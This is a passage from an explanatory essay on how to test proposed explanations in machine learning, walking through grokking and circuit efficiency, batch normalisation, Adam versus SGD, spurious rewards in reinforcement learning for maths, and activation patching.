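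A different cross distinguishes the two explanations. If Mendel crosses the hybrids with wrinkled green plants, his rule predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, while the coins still give 9:3:3:1. Among 1,200 peas, about 300 would be round and yellow under his rule, compared with 675 under the coin explanation.

McCormick responds to the complaint that this standard is too strict for everyday science. He says partial evidence is valuable as long as authors label it as partial, and he asks for the full standard only from those who say they have discovered a general mechanism.

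### Grokking and circuit efficiency

Grokking is a good case for following an explanation from statement to test, because researchers have proposed many explanations for it and the experiments take little compute. Power and colleagues reported it in 2021. In a typical version, a network learns to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. It trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answers all the pairs it trained on correctly but does no better than chance on the rest, so it seems to have memorised the training pairs. After thousands more steps, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbs to nearly 100%.

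Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, set out to explain why a network goes on to improve when it already gets every training example right. Their account depends on weight decay, a common addition to the training loss that penalises large weights:

loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

Cross-entropy measures how much probability the network gives to the right answers. The parameter norm ‖θ‖ measures the overall size of the weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The explanation then goes as follows:

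1. Two kinds of circuit can fit the training data. One memorises the examples, and the other works out the sum in a way that generalises.
2. Even when every training answer is right, the network can lower its cross-entropy by enlarging its logits, the scores it gives to possible answers, because this makes it more confident. Larger logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalises.
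3. The generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large logits with a smaller parameter norm. Training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one.
4. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly. Memorising comes first, and accuracy on unseen pairs rises only once the other circuit takes over.

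Varma and colleagues checked that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking by simulating two lookup tables, one for each circuit, with adjustable strengths. The simulation grokked with all the ingredients in place. When they made the generalising table less efficient, it never took over, and when both tables learned at the same speed, generalisation was not delayed. This shows that the explanation is coherent, but not that real networks work this way, as they make clear.

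The explanation became easier to refute once it covered how efficiency changes as the training set grows. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it needs a larger norm to produce the same logits. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer for new examples and doesn't need to change. Memorising should therefore be more efficient on very small training sets and generalising on large ones, with a critical dataset size in between at which the two are equally efficient.

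To test the claim about efficiency, Varma and colleagues needed networks with only one kind of circuit. To get memorising networks, they trained some on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and assumed that all of these networks' parameter norm went into memorising. On a mechanism card, this would be an assumption about the measurements. To get generalising networks, they trained others on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the known algorithm for modular addition. As predicted, when the dataset grew, memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, and generalising networks did not. The results varied a good deal with the random seed, which fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights.

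Varma and colleagues also used the critical size to predict two behaviours that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported. One, which they called ungrokking, should occur when a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. Memorising then becomes more efficient than generalising, so the network should lose its ability to generalise. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, but their predictions were more specific. Ungrokking should happen even if examples are only removed and none are added, and it should set in sharply around the critical size. The strength of weight decay should make no difference to the final accuracy, because it doesn't alter which circuit is more efficient. To test this, they trained networks on all the pairs, then continued with subsets of various sizes and several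 strengths of weight decay. Accuracy on the removed pairs fell from very high to near zero over a narrow range of sizes, and the curves for different strengths almost coincided. They found the same pattern on many other tasks.

The other new behaviour was semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy when the dataset is close to the critical size and neither circuit dominates. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six clearly ended in this state, including one with 83% accuracy.

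### Why a prediction made in advance counts for more

Researchers who explain a result after seeing it can choose an explanation that fits. Predicting the result in advance tests the explanation better, because they can't yet adjust it to fit. The strength of the test depends on what they would have had to give up if the prediction had failed.

Ungrokking was the riskier of Varma and colleagues' two predictions. Their theory implies that stronger weight decay does not help a network keep its general solution, though it would have been natural to guess that it does. Semi-grokking was the safer prediction because, as they point out, the theory does not strictly imply it. A network trained on a dataset near the critical size might instead end up using only one circuit.

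Some invented probabilities show the difference. Suppose the chance of seeing ungrokking as described was 95% if the theory is right and 10% if it is wrong, and the chance of seeing semi-grokking was 50% and 10%. Finding ungrokking would then multiply the odds on the theory by 9.5, and finding semi-grokking would multiply them by 5. The difference would have been much larger if the predictions had failed. Failing to find ungrokking would have cut the odds to about an eighteenth of their former value (0.05/0.90), but failing to find semi-grokking would have left them at more than half (0.50/0.90). Because that failure would have counted so little against the theory, finding semi-grokking should also count less in its favor.

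### Later tests of the account

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their account is that it relies on weight decay, since networks sometimes grok without it. They call the explanation "incomplete" but not incorrect, and suggest that some other effect of training also favours the generalising circuit. This may be true, but no experiment without weight decay can refute the account until somebody says what that effect is and how to measure it.

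Several later studies examine that case. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained networks on modular addition without weight decay. After the networks had memorised the data, further training mostly enlarged their logits, until the logits were so large that rounding errors turned much of the training signal into zeros and learning stopped. Prieto and colleagues replaced the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, with a version less prone to rounding errors. With this change, the networks grokked while their parameter norm rose substantially, so grokking needs neither weight decay nor a falling norm.

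Prieto and colleagues also removed the part of each update that only enlarges the logits, and the networks then generalised with almost no delay. They take this as evidence that logit growth causes the delay. But the result doesn't clearly count against the circuit efficiency explanation, because a network that can't simply scale up its weights may benefit more from an efficient circuit.

Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, produced grokking with penalties other than weight decay, including one that favours weights of exactly zero. The ordinary parameter norm often grew while these networks generalised. Efficiency could still explain this if it means keeping the training penalty low, whatever that penalty measures, and Varma and colleagues had suggested that similar arguments might hold for other penalties. But researchers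 would have to name the measure before the experiment, because afterwards they could probably find one by which the winning circuit was efficient.

Other studies tested whether the norm itself controls grokking. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found that freely trained networks grokked at almost the same norm each time, varying by only 1–2% across different amounts of training data. This looked like a threshold. But when they held the norm at a fixed multiple ρ of that value throughout training, the networks grokked at whatever norm they were held at, only later at higher ones:

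time to grok ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

By this formula, raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubles the wait. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports pairs of training snapshots with nearly the same norm but very different test accuracy, and presents them as refuting the idea that the norm alone governs grokking.

Neither result refutes Varma and colleagues' account, which concerns how the norm is divided between two circuits. Two networks with the same total norm could divide it quite differently, and even when the total is fixed, a network can lower its loss by shifting norm to the more efficient circuit. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) also points out that their account is mainly about which circuit the network ends up using, not how long the change takes.

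In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a tiny language model of 11,856 parameters on arithmetic tasks and found a sharp threshold in the amount of training data needed to generalise. On one task, none of five runs generalised with 10% of the possible examples, three did with 20%, and all five did with 40%. Ootani describes Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size as the mechanistic counterpart of this threshold. But a threshold alone doesn't distinguish their account from others, since at least one earlier theory of grokking also makes the outcome depend on the amount of data.

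In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) put the critical size for modular addition at about 25% of the pairs. They then trained networks on only 20%, guided by the outputs of a network that had grokked a similar task. These networks generalised without weight decay and with rising norms, which Singh and colleagues present as refuting explanations based on weight decay. The result confirms that weight decay isn't necessary, but it is weak evidence about the critical size, because the guiding network supplies information that the answers alone don't contain. The 25% figure may also depend on training time. Singh and colleagues trained for at most 30,000 passes through the data, whereas some of Varma and colleagues' 200 networks, which had only 12% to 16% of the pairs, generalised perfectly after millions of passes.

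Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, offer a rival explanation. They divide a network into its final layer, which turns features into answers, and everything before it, which computes the features. In their account, the final layer quickly fits the training data while the features improve slowly. They found that the features were already improving before test accuracy rose, which counts against an older theory that features stay almost fixed until grokking begins. The finding is consistent with circuit efficiency, in which the network also learns a general solution slowly.

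On balance, circuit efficiency remains a well-supported explanation of grokking with weight decay, and an unproven one without it. Most of the later evidence concerns the total norm or the amount of data, and is consistent with several explanations. A more direct test would measure the efficiency of each circuit in networks that grok without weight decay, and check whether they stop generalising at the dataset size where memorising becomes more efficient than generalising. Even with weight decay, the explanation is incomplete. The delay depends on generalising circuits developing more slowly than memorising ones, and Varma and colleagues leave the reason for this to future work.

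### Exploring first, confirming afterwards

Much good research begins without a hypothesis, and requiring every study to start with one would do harm. *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann et al., 2024) lists Power and colleagues' report of grokking among influential examples of exploratory research, which looks for patterns and forms hypotheses. Confirmatory research tests an existing hypothesis with a design fixed beforehand. Herrmann and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum and want more of both, but they object that most empirical machine learning is exploratory and presented as confirmatory. Researchers try many variants of a method, keep the best, and then run a statistical test as though they had planned that comparison.

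The objection is therefore right about how research should start, but an explanation should still be testable once somebody offers it. Authors who find a pattern by exploring can say so, suggest a cause and name a result that would refute it. Requiring a hypothesis from the outset could encourage them to write one after seeing the results and present it as if it came first (HARKing).

The stricter remedy is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses, design and analysis before running the experiment, usually as a dated entry in a public registry. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) lists its departures from its registered plan, even harmless ones, so readers can judge whether the changes favoured the hypothesis. For example, the plan was to draw 100 random subsets of the trained networks, but there were never more than 70 possible subsets,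 so the analysis used them all.

Preregistration is less convincing in machine learning because many experiments take only hours, so a researcher could have run one privately before registering the plan. Registering a prediction also doesn't ensure that it distinguishes between explanations. A researcher could register a 9:3:3:1 ratio for Mendel's original cross, find it, and still not have ruled out the coins.

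Experiments that take little compute also make it easy to confirm a result on new runs. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) used 15 training runs to define a measure of when a network's weights become simpler. It then tested its hypothesis about timing only on 15 newly trained networks and reported every result. This guards against a measure that happened to suit the original runs, but not against a wrong explanation, because a misleading pattern can recur in every new run.

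### A vague explanation, rewritten

The following example is constructed. An imaginary paper reports that a network classifies images better if its makers first drop the fifth of the training images with the highest loss. The authors write:

> Our method improves accuracy by removing noisy examples.

"Noisy" might mean mislabelled, blurred or merely unusual, so almost any result would fit. A testable version could read:

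> Dropping the 20% of training images with the highest loss raised test accuracy from 81% to 84%, averaged over ten runs. We suggest that many of these images have wrong labels, which train the network towards wrong answers. If so, the method should help on datasets with many labelling errors and not on carefully checked ones. Another explanation is that the dropped images are difficult, and the network does better without them even if their labels are right. To test this, we will correct every wrong label in the training set and apply the method again. Dropping images should no longer help if wrong labels are the cause, but should still add about three points if difficulty is the cause. We will abandon our explanation if dropping images still adds two points or more, averaged over ten new runs.

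Counting the wrong labels among the dropped images would be easier than relabelling, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right. Mislabelled images tend to have a high loss in either case, so both explanations predict a high count. In the relabelling experiment, a gain of about one point would suggest that wrong labels account for most of the effect and difficulty for some of it. If the authors can't relabel the images, they can still print the paragraph with "we will" changed to "a later study could", so that whoever takes up the question knows which experiment to run.

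## Testing a proposed cause by changing the training

Correcting the labels separates the method from its proposed cause. Dropping high-loss images also removes wrong labels, so switching the method on and off changes both at once. Most explanations of training methods have this problem. Suppose a method helps, and researchers think it does so by changing some property X of the training. An ablation removes both the method and the change in X. If the benefit disappears, the method matters, but the change in X may not be the reason it helps.

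Two more training runs can separate them:

| | X as in ordinary training | X changed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the method | Baseline | Reproduction: change X by other means |
| With the method | Restoration: undo the change in X | The method as published |

If a method helps because it changes X, undoing that change while keeping the rest of the method should remove the benefit, and making the same change without the method should produce it. If undoing the change leaves the benefit intact, the method doesn't need the change, so the explanation is wrong or covers only a small part of the effect. If the benefit vanishes, the evidence is weaker, because the researchers may have damaged the training while undoing the change. If making the change without the method produces the benefit, the change can cause it, though the method might still work in another way.

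### Batch normalisation and internal covariate shift

Networks usually learn from small groups of examples called mini-batches. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed a layer that standardises each activation within its mini-batch. If x is the activation for one example, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation across the mini-batch, the layer outputs

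γ(x − μ)/σ + β

The network learns γ and β along with its other weights, so it can undo the standardisation where that helps. Ioffe and Szegedy added batch normalisation to a leading image classifier and reported the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

Ioffe and Szegedy blamed slow training on internal covariate shift, in which the distribution of activations drifts as earlier layers learn, so later layers have to keep readjusting. They also pointed out that drifting inputs can push a sigmoid unit into the flat part of its curve, where the gradient almost vanishes and learning slows. Batch normalisation, they wrote, takes a step towards reducing the shift "and in doing so dramatically accelerates" training. Later papers repeated this sentence as fact. It contains two claims, that the method makes the distributions more stable and that the extra stability speeds up training.

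*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) tested whether batch normalisation helps training by keeping the distributions of a network's activations stable. They trained VGG, a standard image network, with and without batch normalisation for 15,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The normalised network learned much faster and reached 83% test accuracy, compared with 80% for the other. But plots of the activations over the course of training showed that their distributions were only marginally more stable in the normalised network.

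For the restoration test, they added random noise to every activation after each normalisation layer. The noise had a non-zero mean, and they drew a new mean and variance for it at every training step, so each layer's inputs kept shifting more than in a network with no normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the unnormalised one.

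Batch normalisation still helped even though the added noise made the distributions less stable than before. This result is much easier to interpret than a failure would have been, since noise usually harms training. The noise was also strong enough to matter, because the same amount stopped the unnormalised network from training at all. This suggests that shifting inputs can be harmful and that batch normalisation may protect against them, perhaps because each layer recentres and rescales what the noisy layer before it passes on. But Ioffe and Szegedy claimed that the method works by reducing the shift, and here it worked while the shift was larger.

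A defender of the original account could object that random noise is unlike the shift that comes from learning itself. Santurkar and colleagues therefore measured a second version of internal covariate shift. For each layer, they computed the gradient G, which determines how training will change that layer's weights. They then updated only the earlier layers and computed the gradient again, as G′. The shift is the distance between the two:

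‖G − G′‖

If updates to the earlier layers disturb a later one, the distance between the later layer's gradient before those updates (G) and after them (G′) is large. Batch normalisation left this distance about the same or made it larger. In a 25-layer network without non-linear functions, the unnormalised version had almost no shift. In the normalised version, G and G′ were almost uncorrelated, yet it performed far better. By this measure, batch normalisation doesn't produce the reduction in shift that was supposed to explain its success.

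The experiments refute the two definitions that anybody has measured carefully. Someone could still propose a third, because the original definition is so vague, as *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) also notes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) now says that the original motivation "seems not to be a valid explanation".

### The smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation smooths the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the network's weights. On a smoother surface, the gradient at one point still indicates how the loss will change some distance away, so training can reliably take larger steps. To measure smoothness, they paused at many points in training, moved various distances along the gradient, and recorded how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed by close to a hundred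 times less in the normalised network than in the one without normalisation.

They also proved a bound on the gradient with respect to a layer's outputs. If L is the loss of the ordinary network and L̂ the loss of the same network with batch normalisation, then

‖∇L̂‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²)(‖∇L‖² − a − b)

where a and b are never negative. The bound guarantees a gradient no larger than before as long as γ is no bigger than σ, and they report that σ tends to be large in practice.

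The evidence that batch normalisation helps by smoothing the loss surface is weaker than the evidence against internal covariate shift. Most of the evidence for smoothing comes from comparing networks with and without batch normalisation, so smoothness and the method change together. The closest thing to a reproduction test used other normalisation methods, which divide the activations by different measures of their average size. These made the distributions less stable than in an unnormalised network, but training was about as good as with batch normalisation and the surface was about as smooth. This is further evidence against internal covariate shift, but it only suggests that smoothness is the cause, because all these methods normalise activations and may share other effects. A stronger test would smooth the surface without normalising anything, or keep the normalisation and make the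 surface rough again.

Later work weakened the smoothness account. *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compared a small image network with and without batch normalisation at several learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Normalisation improved the loss surface only when the learning rate was high. The smoothing therefore seems to require both batch normalisation and a high learning rate, whereas earlier studies had credited it to batch normalisation alone.

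*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) measured sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss surface, along the path that training takes. With extremely small steps, the sharpness of a normalised VGG network rose from about 6 to a peak of 2,228. Without normalisation, it rose from 0.6 to 2,462, and might have gone higher, because the researchers stopped that run at only 37% training accuracy when it required too much computation. Still, normalisation didn't keep the surface smooth. With ordinary step sizes, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays near that value. A normalised network may therefore train on a smoother surface because it was given a larger step size, which would reverse the proposed order of cause and effect.

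Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, disproved a lemma from a separate part of the theory. Santurkar and colleagues had stated that, for any initial weights pointing roughly the right way, batch normalisation gives training a better starting point, in the sense that a solution lies closer to those weights. Dannemann and Junike constructed a one-neuron network that starts exactly at its best weights, (1, 3). If the lemma were true, these weights would also be a solution for the normalised version, but the gradient there is (−0.34, 0.11) rather than zero. This counterexample doesn't affect the results on smoothness. It also doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title, because normalisation might still improve the starting point in most real networks.

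*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests another explanation, that the method helps by letting training adjust the length and direction of a weight vector separately. Weight normalisation does this without standardising activations, and it speeds up training in a similar way. The smoothness account has no comparable reproduction of the benefit, though weight normalisation could also smooth the surface. After a decade of work, the first explanation for this widely used method has failed a direct test, and the later ones haven't yet been tested as severely.

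### Why Adam beats gradient descent on Transformers

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, is the simplest common training algorithm. It estimates the gradient g from one mini-batch and moves each weight w a small distance against it:

w ← w − αg

Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced, also takes account of how large each weight's gradients have recently been:

w ← w − αm/(√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of g, v is a running average of g², and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight with small gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients. Adam beats SGD by a wide margin on Transformers trained on text, but its advantage is less consistent on image networks.

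In 2020 Zhang and colleagues proposed that gradient noise causes the difference. A mini-batch gives only an estimate of the true gradient, and they found that the errors in this estimate follow a roughly normal distribution on image tasks. On language tasks the errors have heavier tails, meaning that very large ones are more common. An occasional huge error could disrupt training with SGD, while Adam limits the effect of such errors. Their explanation includes both a cause and a process, but their evidence was that heavy tails and a large gap between Adam and SGD occur on the same tasks, and language and image tasks differ in many other ways.

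Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested the account by removing the noise. If Adam's advantage comes from handling sampling error, it should shrink when a batch contains the whole dataset, because the gradient is then exact. They trained networks on two image tasks and three language tasks, with batches ranging from small to the full dataset. They tuned the step size separately for each combination, since the best value depends on the batch size, and ran each combination with three random seeds.

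Adam's advantage over SGD didn't shrink with full batches, and on some tasks, especially language tasks, it grew. A full batch also means far fewer training steps, so Kunstner and colleagues compared the algorithms again after similar numbers of steps and found that the gap still widened as batches grew. This required stopping the small-batch runs after one pass through the data, when neither algorithm had learned much, so they also plotted the complete runs. Increasing the batch size beyond a certain point barely improved SGD's progress per step, whereas Adam's kept improving. Noise therefore can't be the main reason for the gap, though Kunstner and colleagues allow that heavy-tailed noise might still help describe training with small batches.

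They then looked for the part of Adam that mattered. If m and v contained only the current gradient, Adam's step would be g/√(g²), which is simply the sign of g. This gives sign descent, an algorithm that moves every weight the same distance up or down:

w ← w − α sign(g)

With small batches, sign descent was sometimes worse than SGD. With full batches and momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps, it closed most of the gap with Adam and beat Adam on some tasks. Kunstner and colleagues also tested SGD with the gradient rescaled to a fixed length but its direction unchanged. With full batches, this helped less than sign descent, so the benefit doesn't come only from controlling the length of a step. They say this indicates how Adam might beat SGD, but doesn't explain why equal steps suit language tasks so well.

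Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, proposed that Adam does better because text contains a few very common words and a great many rare ones. The heavy tail here is in the word frequencies, not in the gradient errors. Under gradient descent, the loss falls more slowly on rare words than on common ones, while Adam and sign descent are less sensitive to the imbalance. Kunstner and colleagues also proved, for an idealised version with infinitely small steps, that gradient descent learns rare categories slowly and sign descent does not.

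In their main experiments, which are reproduction tests, they found the same behaviour in language Transformers, image networks and simple linear models when the categories were imbalanced. The linear models have no attention and the image networks don't process text, so neither attention nor language is necessary for the gap. This is much stronger evidence than observing that heavy tails and large gaps occur together, and it supports their description of imbalance as "a key factor". It doesn't show that imbalance accounts for all of Adam's advantage in a large language model.

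Some explanations that seem to compete may describe steps in the same process. Tomihari and Sato (2025) attribute Adam's advantage to gradient heterogeneity, or large differences in gradient between parts of a Transformer, and other researchers have pointed to differences in curvature. In the linear model, class imbalance produced both uneven gradients and uneven curvature. An experiment that evened out the gradients while leaving word frequencies imbalanced could show whether the two are separate causes.

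Word frequencies don't easily explain the effect of batch size. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that carefully tuned SGD with momentum can perform about as well as Adam when language models train on small batches. Kunstner and colleagues had found a large gap at small batch sizes in 2023, but they used a constant step size and left momentum at a standard value. If the newer result holds generally, word frequencies can't explain the gap alone, because the words are just as imbalanced when the batches are small. Imbalance might slow SGD only when it can't compensate by taking many small steps. The gap may therefore have more than one cause, as the title of *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (June 2026) suggests.

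### Random rewards and better mathematics

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The obvious explanation for any improvement is that the model learns from the rewards which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by replacing the rewards with worse ones.

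They began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 test before training. After 300 steps its score had risen with every kind of reward:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
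| Nothing: the reward was random, with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Most of this model's gain therefore does not require correct rewards. But the result depended heavily on the model family. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers, though not clearly when rewarded at random. Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

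Shao and colleagues suggested that the training brings out habits a model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9% of these answers and 28.0% of the others. During training with random or wrong rewards, the share of answers with code rose above 90%. On average across the rewards, 58% of the gain in accuracy came from problems where the model switched from answering in words to answering with code.

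The evidence so far shows only an association, but the researchers also intervened. To reproduce the benefit without training, they made the model begin every answer by saying it would use Python, and its score rose by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's score by 21.6 points, which fits the explanation because that model had no successful habit of using code. They also trained models by rewarding any answer that contained the word "python", and the Qwen mathematical models again improved.

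In one test, Shao and colleagues rewarded an answer only if it met the original condition and contained no Python. Rewarding boxed answers then stopped helping, as predicted. Rewarding wrong answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500, although the gain shrank on harder tests. Code therefore explains only part of the effect. Shao and colleagues mention that training might also encourage the model to repeat itself less, and they present code only as a case study.

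None of this explains how a random reward could encourage any habit. Even if most of the model's answers are correct, random rewards should not reinforce correct answers on average. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward in each group of answers, so an answer with no reward is penalised. Most of the penalised answers would also be correct, so the rewards and penalties should cancel on average.

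Clipping, which limits how far one round of training can change the model, stops random rewards and penalties from fully cancelling. Let R be a token's new probability divided by its old one. GRPO stops raising the probability of tokens in rewarded answers once R exceeds 1.2, and stops lowering it for tokens in penalised answers once R falls below 0.8. Rewards and penalties cancel between these limits, but above 1.2 only penalties still change the token's probability, and below 0.8 only rewards do. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 can never reach the upper limit, since 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, so clipping never blocks the rewards that raise it. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

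They tested the argument by removing clipping in three ways, once by switching it off in the program and twice by changing batch sizes so that it never took effect. Each method could have had side effects, but different ones, and in all three runs random rewards failed to produce the usual rise in code and accuracy. However, training without clipping was very unstable, and with other random seeds it sometimes reached high scores by chance. The experiments therefore support the claim that clipping makes the gain reliable, but not the claim that the gain requires clipping.

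In the first version of their abstract, from June 2025, Shao and colleagues left "the exact mechanism" as "a topic for future work". In the February 2026 revision, they present the clipping bias as their explanation, saying that it "can amplify" habits from pre-training. They add a warning that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability.

### Had the model seen the answers?

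*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes instead that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test problems. Its pre-training text came from the web, where some sites publish benchmark problems with their solutions. Random rewards might then help the model recall answers rather than work them out. To test this, the researchers used newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have appeared in the pre-training text. Correct rewards improved the model on these problems, while random and wrong rewards did not.

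This is evidence for contamination, but the new problems also differ in kind from those in MATH-500, and a habit that helps with competition problems might not help with long calculations. Shao and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison between two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). On the 2024 problems, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points, while correct rewards added 15.3. The 2025 problems were written after the models' training data ended, and on these the gains from rewards other than the correct answer ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each examination has only 30 questions, so the comparison is noisy, but the gains were smaller on the 2025 problems, as expected if contamination were the cause.

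The follow-ups don't settle the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, or how widely it spreads its probability over possible outputs. Lower entropy can also trap a model in poor answers, so it should help only a model whose most likely answers are already good. This fits the difference between model families. Its authors believe their training problems were free of contamination because none of the datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That is useful evidence, but even if the training problems are clean, the model may have memorized the test.

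*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) concludes that random and wrong rewards activate memorised shortcuts, and traces those shortcuts to particular layers by intervening on activations. For these tests, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the model's answer could also change from wrong to right when it starts using code. It would be better to select questions using evidence of leakage from outside the experiment, such as finding the question in a pre-training source.

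The memorisation and amplified-habit explanations could also both be true. Clipping could make a model more likely to do what it already tends to do, which for some test problems may be reciting a memorised answer. To separate the two, researchers could write new competition problems of the same kind and difficulty as those in MATH-500, then check whether encouraging code helps as much on the new problems as on the originals.

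### How these experiments go wrong

A comparison is unfair if researchers tune one side more carefully than the other. The usual signs are a baseline score below what others report for the same model, or a gap that narrows when someone tunes the weaker side. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise this problem about several claims for reinforcement learning, including those for spurious rewards. They argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat good prompting, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues found, for example, that adding one sentence at the start of each answer gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 70% of the gain it got from random rewards, and that irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise its starting score considerably.

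Researchers often change several things at once without meaning to. Larger batches reduce both noise and the number of steps, and batch normalisation allows a higher learning rate, which changes the loss surface too. The error shows up when someone holds the second factor fixed and the effect shrinks, vanishes or reverses. Where researchers can't hold it fixed, they can change the suspected cause in several ways, as Shao and colleagues did with clipping, and see whether the results agree.

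With too few random seeds, a difference between two settings may be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same setting. Signs of this problem in published results include a single curve for each method or wide, overlapping ranges. Suppose training without clipping succeeds on 40% of seeds. Three runs without clipping would then all fail about 22% of the time (0.6³), which would make clipping look essential. Shao and colleagues discovered the instability only because they ran more seeds.

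An explanation based on one model family may describe only that family's training history. A gain that disappears or becomes a loss in other families is a sign of this. Shao and colleagues repeated two published methods on other families. One rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer to each test question, and the other trains it on a single example. Both helped Qwen models but, with few exceptions, had no effect on the others.

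These failures may also be due to unequal tuning. Shao and colleagues say they lacked the resources to search widely for settings that suited the new models. For the single-example method, they gave every model the same example, though the method's inventors had said that different models may need different ones. Their changes to the set-up may even have hurt a Qwen model, which scored 54.8% in their experiment, while the version released by its original trainers scored 71.2%. Researchers need to tune the experiment for other model families before concluding that a cause operates in only one.

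## Testing a proposed mechanism inside a trained model

Training experiments can show what improved a model's mathematics, but not how the trained model gets from a problem to an answer. To find that out, researchers have to examine and change the activations of a finished model. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscience to put the questions in order:

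1. Can researchers read the information out of the activations?
2. Does the model use it?
3. What does each component do with it?
4. How do the components fit together?

A probe can test whether information is present in a model's activations, which is a question about association, but testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

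An intervention can change behaviour without revealing what a component does. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch immediately impairs its singing, yet birds recover their song after the region is destroyed. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so the immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution.

The fourth question usually takes several interventions to answer. For example, while a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex hold the plan for it. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Together, these results suggest that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

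Hu and colleagues don't expect every study to answer all of these questions or to follow this order. Researchers may also have to return to an earlier question after answering a later one, for instance if they find that the information is spread over many components rather than held in the one under study.

### Activation patching step by step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a Transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block. The heads and the feed-forward block all read from the residual stream and add their outputs to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, which are scores for each possible next token.

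Activation patching can target any of these outputs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved clean one. Let the model recompute everything that depends on it.
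4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeat the test for other components.

A common measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Researchers usually put it on a standard scale:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

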